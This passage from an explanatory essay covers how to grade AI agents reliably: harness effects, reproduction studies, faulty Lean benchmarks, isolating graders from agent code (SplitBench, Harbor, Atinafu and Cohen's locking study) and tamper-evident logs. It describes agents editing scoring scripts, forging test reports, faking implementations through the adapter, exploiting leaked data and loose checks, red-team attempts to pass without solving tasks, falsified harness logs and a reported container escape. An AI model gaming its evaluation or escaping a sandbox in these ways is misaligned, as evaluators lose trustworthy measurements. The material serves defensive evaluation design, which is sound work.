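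The third and fourth rows are marked "grade" instead of "fail" because a run can end badly after the work is done. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 52,168 runs and recorded separately whether each ended normally and how well it did the task. The study paired each model with several harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work lasting several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 12 out of 100 with the Codex CLI harness, even though every run ended normally. It scored 59 with DeepAgents, where only 53 per cent of runs ended normally.

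How an evaluator scores runs that end abnormally can change which system wins. On 45 programming tasks, MiniMax M3 scored 31.1 per cent with DeepAgents and 30.6 per cent with Codex CLI. When Zhang and colleagues gave credit only for runs that ended normally, the DeepAgents score fell to 25.6 per cent and the Codex CLI score stayed the same. A customer who buys the model and harness together can reasonably count a harness crash as the agent's failure. Someone comparing models should test each one with several harnesses.

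The rule for replacing runs must apply to passes as well as failures. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and the evaluator looks for equipment faults only after a failure. If she wrongly blames the equipment for half of the failures and runs those tasks once more, the agent's measured success rate rises to 62.5 per cent. STAGE-Claw avoids this by defining a valid run without reference to its score. A run is valid if the environment was correct at the start and the grading finished, and Liang and colleagues count the first valid run of each task.

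### Research results

Re-running research code is hard even when the result is right. Wang and colleagues took 36 papers with public code from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and had people try to reproduce 1,463 of the reported figures. They matched 1,029 of them, or 70.3 per cent. Another 183 experiments ran but gave a different number, 186 would not run because of missing files or faulty code, and 65 needed too much computing power or restricted access. Only the 183 are evidence against the published figures, so an evaluator who recorded all 434 unmatched results as failures to reproduce would make the research look much worse than the evidence warrants.

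Four AI models then tried to reproduce the 1,029 matched figures, each in a fresh session. With the papers' original code, they succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time on average. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 prepare an improved package for each paper, with repaired code, instructions for setting up the environment, a script to start each experiment, and a guide explaining the choices. With these packages, the average rose to 92.6 per cent, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 21.6 to 3.9 percentage points.

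The outcome of a re-run depends partly on the skill of whoever does it. The evaluator can reduce this dependence by asking the agent to submit a start script and a list of software versions with its code. Repairing the code during grading is riskier, because a submission that should have failed may pass if the repair is too generous. The evaluator should at least record every change and confirm that it lets the program run without altering what the program measures.

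A matching number isn't enough either, because research code often comes with a file of the original scores. In nine of the runs in RECLAIM, the main fault was that the agent repeated a number from the authors' files. Wang and colleagues therefore had a separate auditor trace every result to a new execution. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) is stricter and gives no credit for a correct number if the method behind it was invalid or unclear. That seems right for research, where two mistakes can cancel out and produce the expected figure.

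### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics allows a much stronger form of recomputation. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that if an AI's proof passes this check and uses no unproved assumptions, it can be wrong only if the kernel is wrong, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

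But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a translated problem can look right but mean something else. It can also contain assumptions that contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows and the proof is worthless.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a search for such faults in five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. The programs used in the search produced 4,833 warnings, but many are duplicates, because the variants share problems, and some are false alarms. In 398 cases, the programs proved the fault, for example by finding a counterexample to the statement. Such faults can raise a model's score if the statement is easier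 than intended, or lower it if the statement is false and so has no proof.

The versions of Lean and its main library also need to be pinned, because both change quickly and an update may break an old proof or change a definition. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug could make Lean report success for a proof that the kernel had not properly checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for one AI model depended on this bug. They recommend using a corrected version and listing the axioms that each proof relies on.

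The most prominent current case is OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI published a paper claiming that solutions can break down in finite time, together with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found differences. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of the input up to order m + 4. The closest Lean result needs derivatives of the input up to order m + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims.

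This does not show that the written proof is wrong, and they explicitly make no claim about that. They think the Lean code proves the theorem but can't show that the paper's argument is correct. They illustrate this with the task of proving that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A faulty written proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the faulty proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors, and the kernel accepted it.

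An accepted Lean proof of the right statement is enough if an agent has to establish that a theorem is true. If it has to write a correct paper, somebody must also check the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation between written and formal mathematics is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result concerns the worst case, so a mathematician can still compare one lemma with its translation, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

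Comparing the statements takes far less work than checking the proof because the statements are usually much shorter. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites Kallel and El Louadi's analysis of another set of AI-written results, in which the statements a person had to read were a small fraction of the checked code. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a sensible division of labour for results in system identification, a branch of engineering mathematics. Claude Code helped write the Lean code, the kernel checked the proofs, and the researchers compared the formal statements with their original results.

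## Keeping the agent from writing the result

When an evaluator runs a submitted program, the agent's code can still act even though the agent has stopped. The code runs close to the tests, the tools they use and the file that will hold the verdict, and it can change anything it can access, even in a clean environment.

Houlamy and colleagues account for the possibility that code will forge its report and design it to break the program that reads it. But interference can also be innocent. In twelve of their comparisons between two graders, the agent had changed a project's test files to fit its own code or had added tests that didn't compile. Programmers routinely do both, and here these edits changed the original grader's verdict. A good arrangement works whether or not the interference is deliberate, so nobody has to find out what the agent intended.

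The simplest protection is not to run the agent's code. The ledger for order 4471 and the saved predictions for the shop's messages are data, which a grader can read without running anything. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to find the winning moves in a chess position. The grader only reads the moves from a file and compares them with the right ones, regardless of what program the agent used to find them. The file still needs a size limit and a strict format, because badly formed data can crash the program that reads it.

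### Four arrangements, from weakest to strongest

If the grader does have to run the agent's code, there are four main ways to organise it.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Grading in the agent's own environment | Only what the task's author thinks of protecting | The tests, the tools they use, the verdict file, and interference from programs the agent left running |
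| Locked or hashed grading files | The scoring code | Loose checks, and submitted code that runs inside the scoring program |
| Separate test environment | The tests, from everything in the agent's sandbox except the submission | The submission still runs beside the tests and can falsify their report |
| Split verification | The expected answers and the verdict | Loose checks, the way a value came about, and flaws in the sandbox |

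Terminal-Bench 2.0 used the weakest arrangement and ran its tests in the agent's own container. Its tasks follow the format of Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks. According to Harbor's description of the format, the score file is in the environment's filesystem. So when the agent and tests share an environment, the agent works on the same disk that will later hold its score. There have been four versions since 2.0, and the latest has a hardened grader.

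Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, runs its scoring code on the host, where the agent can't edit it. That is enough for a task that ends in a short written answer. But in a programming task, a scorer that needs to run the agent's program typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked, among the files and programs the agent left there, so the agent could tamper with the measurements the scoring code relies on.

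### Locking the grading files

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how much it helps to lock the scoring code. It gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small photographs, and telling positive sentences from negative ones. Each run started in a fresh folder with the data, a training script and a scoring script. The agent could propose changes to any file, and a program then ran both scripts.

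An agent can get a false score by changing the scoring script or by training on the test data. Atinafu and Cohen tested a defense against each, separately and together. In the first, the evaluator hashes the scoring script to detect changes, and calculates the score with a clean copy kept elsewhere so that those changes can't affect it. The second blocks any attempt to open the test data during training.

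They ran a scripted attack that always tries both methods, and two ordinary agents that were told to improve the score but were not told to tamper with it. They did 120 scripted runs and 240 ordinary runs for each of two language models in each setting.

| What the evaluator locked | Scripted attack falsified the scoring | Scripted attack used the test data | Ordinary runs with a compromised score |
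|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The scoring script | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary agents tried to change the scoring in half of their runs. Locking the scoring script cut the share of compromised scores from 50 per cent to zero. However, the second column shows that an agent determined to cheat could still have used the test data.

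The 50 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often a current agent would attempt this. The models were TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, which are small and old by current standards. Any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt, even a harmless one. The figure also combines two agents with the same number of runs each, so it would be the same if one agent always edited the script and the other never did.

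The fall to zero, on the other hand, follows from the design. The evaluator takes the score from its own copy, so edits to the agent's copy can't change the score, whichever model makes them. The finding that ordinary agents never accessed the test data is weaker, because the logging could miss files opened by a separate program.

The lock made ordinary runs 25 to 31 per cent longer at the median. Control runs, in which the agent changed nothing, produced no false accusations and took only about 2 per cent longer with both locks. In 11 of the 240 control runs without any lock, the reported score differed from the trusted one for no visible reason, and Atinafu and Cohen rightly recorded those as inconclusive.

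### What a lock leaves open

Scoring code can be faulty even if no one tampers with it. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an agent writes a series of programs for a scientific or engineering problem and a server scores each one. The agent's container never holds the scoring code, and the server runs every submission in a separate container. They took many of their scoring programs from earlier research, and several had faults that restricting access to the code would not have prevented.

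Some checks were too loose. In one task, a program has to remove the noise from a signal, but the scorer didn't check the length of the result. A program that returned only two data points scored 0.9259. After Farahbakhsh and colleagues corrected this, the best score by any system was 0.7948. In another task, which rearranges a table so that a language model can process it more efficiently, the scorer didn't check that the returned table had the same contents. A table made of one constant row scored 0.994, against 0.737 for the best legitimate answer.

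The corrected signal task still uses a formula that rewards smoothness, so the true signal would score only 0.727. All five systems in the comparison scored higher than that, so a higher score doesn't mean a better recovery of the signal. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the formula to make their scores comparable with older ones. That is a fair reason, but the scores are unsuitable for judging how well these systems remove noise.

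Other scorers ran the submission inside the program that calculated the score, so the submission could change the calculation in memory. One submission did this in the signal task and got a score of 200 million. Another supplied a score of one billion, which the evaluator reported unchanged. The scoring files were intact both times, so comparing hashes would not have detected the tampering. In the table task, the file format used to return the answer could carry code, which ran when the scorer opened the file. Farahbakhsh and colleagues now run each submission separately from the program that calculates the score, and that program accepts only the expected types of data from the submission.

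The last kind of fault leaked information to the agent. In a load-balancing task, a program has to plan for a workload it hasn't seen. The environment that ran the agent's submissions contained that workload, though the agent's sandbox didn't. Programs that read it got past a filter for suspicious words in the code and raised their balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. The scorer also returned whatever a program printed, and it used the same workloads in the same order every time. Some programs printed their inputs, and later programs contained the answers, which raised the best score from 0.153 to 0.201. An evaluator who gives an agent feedback between attempts should therefore return the score but withhold printed output and error messages.

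Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe the patterns they came across while adapting these tasks. They did not attempt a complete audit, so the scorers may have other faults.

### A separate test environment

With a separate environment, the evaluator copies only the submission into a second sandbox and runs the tests there, leaving behind everything else the agent changed. This would have prevented the Terminal-Bench failure in which the agent's changes affected the program that runs the tests, because that program isn't part of the submission.

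Harbor (2026) introduced such a sandbox in May 2026 as an option. The task's author lists the files to copy, and programs that are still running aren't copied. *Environment variables*, a page in Harbor's current documentation, labels the separate sandbox as the default. The shared one is still available, so readers have to check which mode a Harbor benchmark uses. According to the same page, a password in the general environment settings reaches the agent's sandbox, so a password that only the grader needs belongs in the verifier's settings.

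The order in which an evaluator collects evidence also matters. Harbor's *Results and artifacts* describes a run with a second service beside the agent. In the refund task, this service could be the test shop's database. Harbor copies the agent's files, stops the agent's container, and then collects evidence from the second service. By then, no program the agent left running can change the ledger. But such a program could still change the agent's own files, because Harbor copies those before it stops the container.

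When tests run in a separate environment, the agent's submission is still there with them. The SWE-bench harness, the program that grades SWE-bench tasks, applies the agent's changes in a fresh container, runs the tests there, and reads the results from the log they print. The agent's code runs during the tests and can write false passes to that log, which the harness catches only if the test command also ends with an error. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, uses Harbor's separate sandbox, but any file that the agent's changes add is present when the tests run.

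Computer design has a version of this problem that is hard to avoid. *ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 20 design problems and lets them run their own simulations in some settings, but only a run in an isolated container produces an official score. In one problem, the agent writes the rule a processor uses to decide what to keep in its cache. The simulator has to execute that rule to measure it, so the agent's code runs inside the official simulator even though the isolation keeps the agent itself out.

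Zeng and colleagues, whose study Houlamy and colleagues cite, provide some evidence on how much this weakness matters. They moved the tests for Terminal-Bench tasks into a separate clean container and hardened them over several rounds, but their strongest attacker, which could read the tests, still succeeded in 63 per cent of its attempts.

In October 2026 Harbor added a tool called the Rewardkit Worker, which runs submitted code in the test container under an account with few permissions. This is stronger than an ordinary separate environment, but the expected answers stay in the same container, protected only by file permissions. Each task's author also has to decide whether to use the tool and which of its results to trust.

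The table places these frameworks on the scale, mostly as Houlamy and colleagues describe them.

| Framework | Where the submitted code runs | What the verdict rests on | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor, shared sandbox (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | The agent's own sandbox | Tests in that sandbox | Agent's own environment |
| Inspect, when a scorer runs submitted code | Usually the agent's own sandbox | Measurements from that sandbox, scored on the host | Agent's own environment, with protected scoring code |
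| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container | The test log from that container | Separate test environment |
| Harbor, separate sandbox (DeepSWE) | A second sandbox | Tests in that sandbox | Separate test environment |
| Harbor with the Rewardkit Worker | The test container, under a restricted account | A grader in the same container | Separate test environment, with further restrictions |
| SplitBench | A fresh environment for each test or group of tests | Returned values, compared outside | Split verification |

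### Split verification, step by step

Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench to apply split verification to existing benchmarks. The idea has a history in programming competitions, whose organisers have run strangers' code for decades. A 2021 survey of their graders recommended keeping the trusted parts away from the submissions. Unlike a competition entry, which is a single program, an agent's work may include changes to anything in its sandbox.

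A DeepSWE task shows how SplitBench works. The agent has to extend the interpreter that runs code in ABS, a small scripting language. A slice in ABS selects part of a text, and the agent must add a step, so that "abcdef"[::2] takes every second letter and gives "ace". In the original benchmark, one test file contains both the expression and the expected "ace", and it runs in the same environment as the agent's code. SplitBench handles the task as follows.

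1. *Capture.* After the agent's environment has stopped, SplitBench compares the interpreter's source folder with the original and copies the files that differ, with a hash for each. It leaves out test files, compiled files and everything outside the folder.
2. *Replay.* It puts the changed files onto a clean copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter there.
3. *Challenge.* The grader, which runs outside this environment, sends in a list of expressions that includes "abcdef"[::2]. It doesn't send the expected results.
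4. *Returned value.* A small program called the adapter gives each expression to the interpreter and sends back what comes out, without judging it.
5. *Comparison.* The grader checks that the reply has the right form and size, and then compares each value with the expected one. If the interpreter returned "ace", this expression passes.

The whole task has 109 such inputs, taken from the benchmark's 12 original tests. The adapter is about 300 lines of code and the grader about 260.

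Suppose the agent never implemented steps, but its code takes over the test environment and reports that all the tests passed. The report has no effect, because the grader compares values and the report contains none. To pass, the code would have to return "ace" and the correct results for all the other inputs, which it receives only during the test. It can't get those results from outside, since the environment has no network connection and SplitBench destroys it afterwards. For a well-tested feature, the practical way to produce the right values is to implement the feature. This protection fails if the agent already knows the answers, so hidden data have to stay hidden here too.

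SplitBench also uses a new environment for each test, or for each group of tests that the original benchmark runs together. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent writes a program that has to work in both Python and C. The original tests run the two versions one after the other in the same place, so the Python version can tamper with the C version before the C version is tested. SplitBench prevents this by running them in separate environments. If the original tests draw random inputs, the grader draws them using a secret seed, so an agent that has read the grading code still can't predict them.

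### Why errors count as failures

If the adapter crashes, takes too long, uses too much memory or returns a malformed reply, SplitBench fails the submission on that test, just as it would for a wrong value. An attempt is invalid only if there is a fault in the evaluator's own equipment, such as the software that starts the containers. An invalid attempt gets no verdict and never counts as a pass.

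The rule is needed even though a crash can have an innocent cause, because the submission controls the environment in which the adapter runs, and any milder rule would let an agent benefit from crashes. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and on 30 of the other 50 its code crashes the test. An evaluator who drops the crashed runs would report 50 successes out of 70, or 71 per cent. Counting crashes as passes would inflate the score even more. In five of Houlamy and colleagues' comparisons, the original grader of one DeepSWE task recorded crashed tests as passed.

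Averages can hide the same problem. When Wang and colleagues calculate how often an agent beats the reference design in ArchEval, they count designs that fail to build, time out or break a constraint as losses. They average performance over valid designs only, so they publish the number of failures next to that average.

The refund case is different because the payment system belongs to the evaluator. If that system is down when the grader tries to read the ledger, the agent had no influence on the outage, so "undecided" is the right verdict. By contrast, when the submission's own environment breaks, the evaluator has no trustworthy way to find out why.

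A submission's reply can also crash the grader. In an early version of one SplitBench task, the grader used a number from the reply to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have used up all the machine's memory. SplitBench now limits every grader's memory and time, and the test fails if a reply pushes the grader over a limit. If the machine might have caused the crash, grading the same submission once more does no harm, as long as a second crash counts as a failure.

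The drawback of the rule is that the evaluator's mistakes can count against the agent. SplitBench rejected the work from seven runs by GPT-6.1 Sol because it contained a type of file link that two of the tasks, through an error in their conversion, didn't accept. Running a known correct solution through the grader would have revealed this error only if that solution contained such a link. It is therefore worth having a person review submissions that the grader rejected without testing.

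### How well SplitBench graded

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180. They converted 112 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 68 of Terminal-Bench's 89, so the success rate on another benchmark might be much higher or lower than the overall rate.

AI agents did most of the conversion work. One Claude Opus 5.5 agent rewrote a task's grading and another looked for faults, repeating until the second had no more objections. This took a median of just under two hours per task and would have cost about $10 at public prices, not counting the agents that coordinated the work or later changes to the conversion rules. The reviewing agents were necessary, since they found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including security problems in 67.

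Houlamy and colleagues accepted a conversion only if it passed a correct solution, failed an unchanged project, gave plausible wrong solutions the same verdict as the original grader, and rejected deliberate attempts to tamper with the grading. Of the 429 tampering attempts in these trials, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. The 230 is more informative than the zero, which is not independent evidence of SplitBench's strength because the researchers would have excluded any conversion that accepted a tampering attempt.

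To see whether the conversions changed the verdicts on ordinary work, they had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempt the tasks and ran both graders on the files. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7 per cent. The 18 disagreements were the twelve cases of altered tests, the five crashes and one program whose behaviour depended on timing. These figures leave out the seven runs with rejected links. Counting them as disagreements would lower the agreement to 98.2 per cent. Another 19 comparisons are missing for other reasons, such as tests that never finished.

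This close agreement shows that SplitBench grades much like the original benchmark, but both graders could still be wrong. If a test accepts bad work, both will normally pass that work, and the comparison will count this as agreement.

The hardest test was a set of deliberate attacks in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to get a pass on each task without solving it. In one round it had only a general description of SplitBench, and in the other it could also read the task's grading code but not the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and the other 307 ended as follows.

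| | General description only | With the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through loose original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

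Most of the passes reflect the quality of the original tests, so the 75 per cent is a poor measure of how secure SplitBench is. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to count the tokens (units of text) in a dataset. The test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file, so it passed a file that also contained millions of wrong ones. Such tests passed submissions on 34 of the 180 tasks. When Houlamy and colleagues ran the original graders on the 47 submissions concerned, 40 passed there too.

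The faked implementations are more troubling because better isolation wouldn't prevent them. The adapter has to load the agent's code to run it, so that code can interfere with the adapter. In one task, the agent had to make a library reject certain unsafe inputs. It left the library unchanged and wrote code that made the adapter return the correct rejections. The grader received the correct values but couldn't check where they came from. In all three cases, the attacker needed the grading code to work out what the tests expected. Stricter tests or a person reading the submission might catch these fakes.

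None of the 307 attempts succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench, which suggests that fewer than about 1 per cent of similar attacks would. But the attacker was told not to escape the container, gain extra permissions, or attack the components that control its network access. Houlamy and colleagues checked those defences by reviewing the code themselves, which is a weaker test than an attack.

The attacker also made 360 attempts against the original graders, but its own safeguards stopped 264 of them. Of the 96 that finished, 71 passed without solving the task, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71. The 96 may not be typical of all the attempts. Even so, separating the tests from the verdict appears to have removed most of the ways to get a false pass, and loose tests now account for most of what remains.

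### What split verification does not cover

Of the 22 tasks that didn't convert, 14 fell outside SplitBench's design. Three required the agent to leave a service running, such as a server. SplitBench copies only files, so the service would be gone by the time of grading. Four set a speed target, which SplitBench can't verify because the submission controls the environment it runs in. Five needed special privileges or parts of the system that SplitBench doesn't allow, and in two the work could have been anywhere on the disk. The other eight tasks were too large, had a reference solution that failed the benchmark's own tests, or ran into similar practical limits.

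An evaluator could still grade some of this work, for instance by sending requests to a running server from a machine that the agent doesn't control and comparing the replies there. Houlamy and colleagues leave running services to future work. They note that agents operating a desktop or a browser raise the same difficulty, because the result of many of their tasks is the state of a running system.

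Within the converted tasks, SplitBench also makes an exception for regression tests, which check that the agent hasn't broken anything that used to work. Most DeepSWE tasks come with these tests, sometimes thousands of them, and rewriting each one to return values would have taken a lot of work. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench therefore accepts the pass or fail that the project's own test runner reports for them. The agent's code can forge these reports, as it could in the original benchmark. It can't pass by forgery alone, because SplitBench still checks the new feature by value. But a submission could add the feature correctly, break something else and hide the damage, which may be as bad for users as a missing feature. So a pass on one of these tasks is good evidence that the new feature works, but weaker evidence that the rest of the software still does.

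Finally, the whole design depends on the sandbox. SplitBench uses Docker containers, which share the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. Houlamy and colleagues assume that the kernel has no flaw an agent could exploit. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take full control of the host machine. A similar escape in SplitBench would expose the expected answers and the verdict. Evaluators should install security updates promptly and could replace the containers with small virtual machines, which have their own kernels. Putting the grader on a different physical machine would also help, since escaped code would not find the answers on the agent's machine.

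## Keeping a record that cannot be altered unnoticed

Split verification keeps the agent from writing the verdict, but other people may be able to change the file that stores it. A developer might correct a score by hand without telling anyone, and a company that sells the agent has a reason to raise one. Evaluation software often does little to prevent this. The Inspect framework saves its logs by default in a subfolder of the evaluator's working directory, according to *Log Files*, a page in UK AISI's documentation. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for agent evaluations, describes its current reports as unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit.

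### What to keep

The program that recognises complaints among a shop's messages labelled 840 of 1,000 correctly. Suppose the task required 900. The table lists what the evaluator should keep so that someone else can re-examine the verdict a year later.

| Item | In the complaints example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The program and its 1,000 predictions, with a hash of each file | Does the verdict belong to this work? |
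| Reference version | Version 2 of the hidden labels | Did a wrong label affect the count? |
| Grader version | The counting script and the image it ran in | Did the script have a bug that somebody has since fixed? |
| Raw output | Each prediction beside its label, and any error messages | Which predictions were wrong? |
| Verdict | 840 correct, fail | What did the evaluator decide? |
| Time | 3 March, 14:05, from a clock the agent can't set | Did the grading come before a change to the labels? |
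| Writer | The grading service's own account | Who could have written this entry? |

If the grader is a language model, its version includes the model, the prompt and the marking scheme. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a signed bundle that lets an outsider check that the approved model, prompt and marking scheme were used, and that the model graded the file the applicant submitted.

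Discarding evaluation records limits what a later audit can establish. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 finished runs from 15 benchmarks, using the task description, the transcript, the submitted files and the grader's output. In one benchmark, they found an empty submission that had received full credit. The score alone would have looked like an ordinary success, and they could tell that the submission was empty only because it had been saved.

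### Three protections

*Append-only storage* allows new entries to be added but not changed or deleted afterward. The grader gets a credential that can only add entries, readers get one that can only read them, and the agent gets neither. If the storage works properly, nobody can use those credentials to alter an entry. But the storage administrator can usually change its settings. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the log runs on the operator's own systems.

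*Chained hashes* connect each entry to the one before it. In *Mandato* (2026), a system that logs decisions about what agents may do, the hash of entry i is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the content of the entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two pieces are joined together. If someone changes an old entry, its content no longer agrees with its hash. No secret is involved, so anyone can check the chain.

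A *digital signature* is a code that the writer of an entry calculates from its content and a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this content, so a person who can edit the file but doesn't have the key can't produce a valid signature for a changed entry.

However, whoever holds the key can sign a second, different version. Keita and Homan (2026) therefore propose in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that an independent service hold the key instead of the researcher. Their tool, K-Veritas, records an experiment on the researcher's machine and sends the service only a hash of the record, so the service can sign the record without seeing the data. This arrangement fails if someone steals the service's key or if the researcher's operating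 system gives the tool false readings.

### A chain of three entries

Suppose the evaluator grades three complaints programs, which get 840, 792 and 921 messages right. To show how the chain works, we can use a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 17, adds three times the new score, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses 0.

- Entry 1: 17 × 0 + 3 × 840 = 2,520, so the hash is 520.
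- Entry 2: 17 × 520 + 3 × 792 = 11,216, so the hash is 216.
- Entry 3: 17 × 216 + 3 × 921 = 6,435, so the hash is 435.

Somebody now changes the second score from 792 to 912, which turns a fail into a pass. To check the chain, a reader recalculates each hash from the entry's score and the hash stored in the previous entry.

| | Original | Score changed | Score and its hash changed | Chain rebuilt from entry 2 |
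|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 840, hash 520 | 840, hash 520 | 840, hash 520 | 840, hash 520 |
| Entry 2 | 792, hash 216 | 912, hash 216 (should be 576) | 912, hash 576 | 912, hash 576 |
| Entry 3 | 921, hash 435 | 921, hash 435 | 921, hash 435 (should be 555) | 921, hash 555 |
| Result of the check | Valid | Mismatch at entry 2 | Mismatch at entry 3 | Valid |

Replacing the hash of the second entry only moves the mismatch to the third. But someone who can write to the whole file can recalculate every later hash, producing a valid chain with a false score in it. This works even with the hash functions used in real systems, such as SHA-256. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, but rebuilding the chain requires only the same calculation that the original writer did.

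The remedy is to give a copy of the last hash to someone else. If a customer wrote down 435 on the day of the tests, they can detect the change because the rebuilt chain ends in 555. The copy also makes it possible to detect entries deleted from the end of the chain. If somebody deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, but it ends in 216 instead of 435. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes the same limit for a chained log of agents' requests, where a rewrite of the whole database is detectable only if an outside party holds the last hash.

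An outside timestamp service can do what the customer does. In *Mandato*, such a service dates a summary of the log at regular intervals. Entries written since the last summary have no outside protection yet, so an evaluator should deposit a hash of the log with the service at least as often as she publishes scores.

### What a valid signature does not show

If the grader had matched the predictions to the wrong labels and counted 510 correct, the signature on 510 would have been just as valid as one on 840. Keita and Homan similarly point out that a badly designed experiment is still bad even if its numbers are genuine.

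The writer may also have recorded something false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with aider, a harness for coding agents. They added a hash chain to aider's log and made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, another harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, 19 of its 28 logs in one set of runs lacked calls that the model had made.

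Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no protection of an agent's own log can reveal an action the log omits. Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends. Compare a month in which this is true with one that is identical except for an extra, unapproved email that the agent's log omits. Both months produce the same log, with the same signatures and hashes, so an auditor who has only the log can't tell them apart and can't safely confirm the claim. She needs a record from a system that every email must pass through, such as the firm's mail gateway. In an example Zhao constructed, a signed log of three emails passes every check, although the gateway recorded four.

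But she can disprove the claim with a single email that is missing from a complete register of approvals, just as a second payment in the ledger is enough to fail the refund on order 4471.

Dai and colleagues built such an additional record for coding agents. A process outside the harness logs every message to and from the model, every program started and every file changed. A script compares this record with the harness's log to find missing and fabricated entries. The comparison found all 28 falsifications. In a later test on 84 runs, it reported 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs. The model's provider had kept its own copies of the 708 calls in those runs, and every copy matched.

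Careful reading was much less effective. On another set of 115 altered logs, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 49 per cent as altered and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the originals. Human readers recognised 37 per cent and wrongly suspected 10 per cent. The tasks took at most seven minutes each, but there is no obvious reason why longer logs would be easier to check by reading. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

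### A worked case: Truthgate

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) combines most of these protections in one grading system for coding agents. Its tasks come from ImpossibleBench, which alters the visible tests so that no correct program can pass them. An agent that passes must have fitted its code to a faulty test, which Ghosh counts as cheating.

1. The agent works in a container without network access. A recorder on the host, outside the container, signs every tool call.
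2. The container stops, and only then does the host copy the agent's files.
3. The host runs hidden checks on the copy, in new containers. These are the task's original, correct tests.
4. Fixed rules produce a verdict from the tool calls, the changed files, the network counters and the checks. The host signs the verdict along with a hash of every piece of evidence.

To recheck a verdict, a program verifies the signatures, checks the recorded calls and evidence files against what the host signed, applies the same rules again, and compares the new verdict with the original. In the largest study, all 1,275 verdicts matched the originals when rechecked.

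Re-running the grader this way can't show that the rules are good. In a pilot, one rule flagged an honest agent for trying to use the network because the agent's program contained a variable called "nc", which is also the name of a networking tool. Re-running the grader with the same rule would have repeated the error.

Ghosh is the paper's only author and also wrote Tracekit, the software that signs the records. Ghosh says the signing keys stayed on the host but concedes that the evidence doesn't prove this, and anyone with the keys could have signed a false record. The run records are available only to reviewers, on request, because the task data's licence is unclear. Ghosh has published hashes of the signed records from the three main studies, which would expose later changes to those records. But the hashes are in the company's own repository, so they would expose changes made by Ghosh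 only if someone else has saved a copy of them. An independent group should repeat the work before anyone relies heavily on it.

#### What the judge and the rules caught

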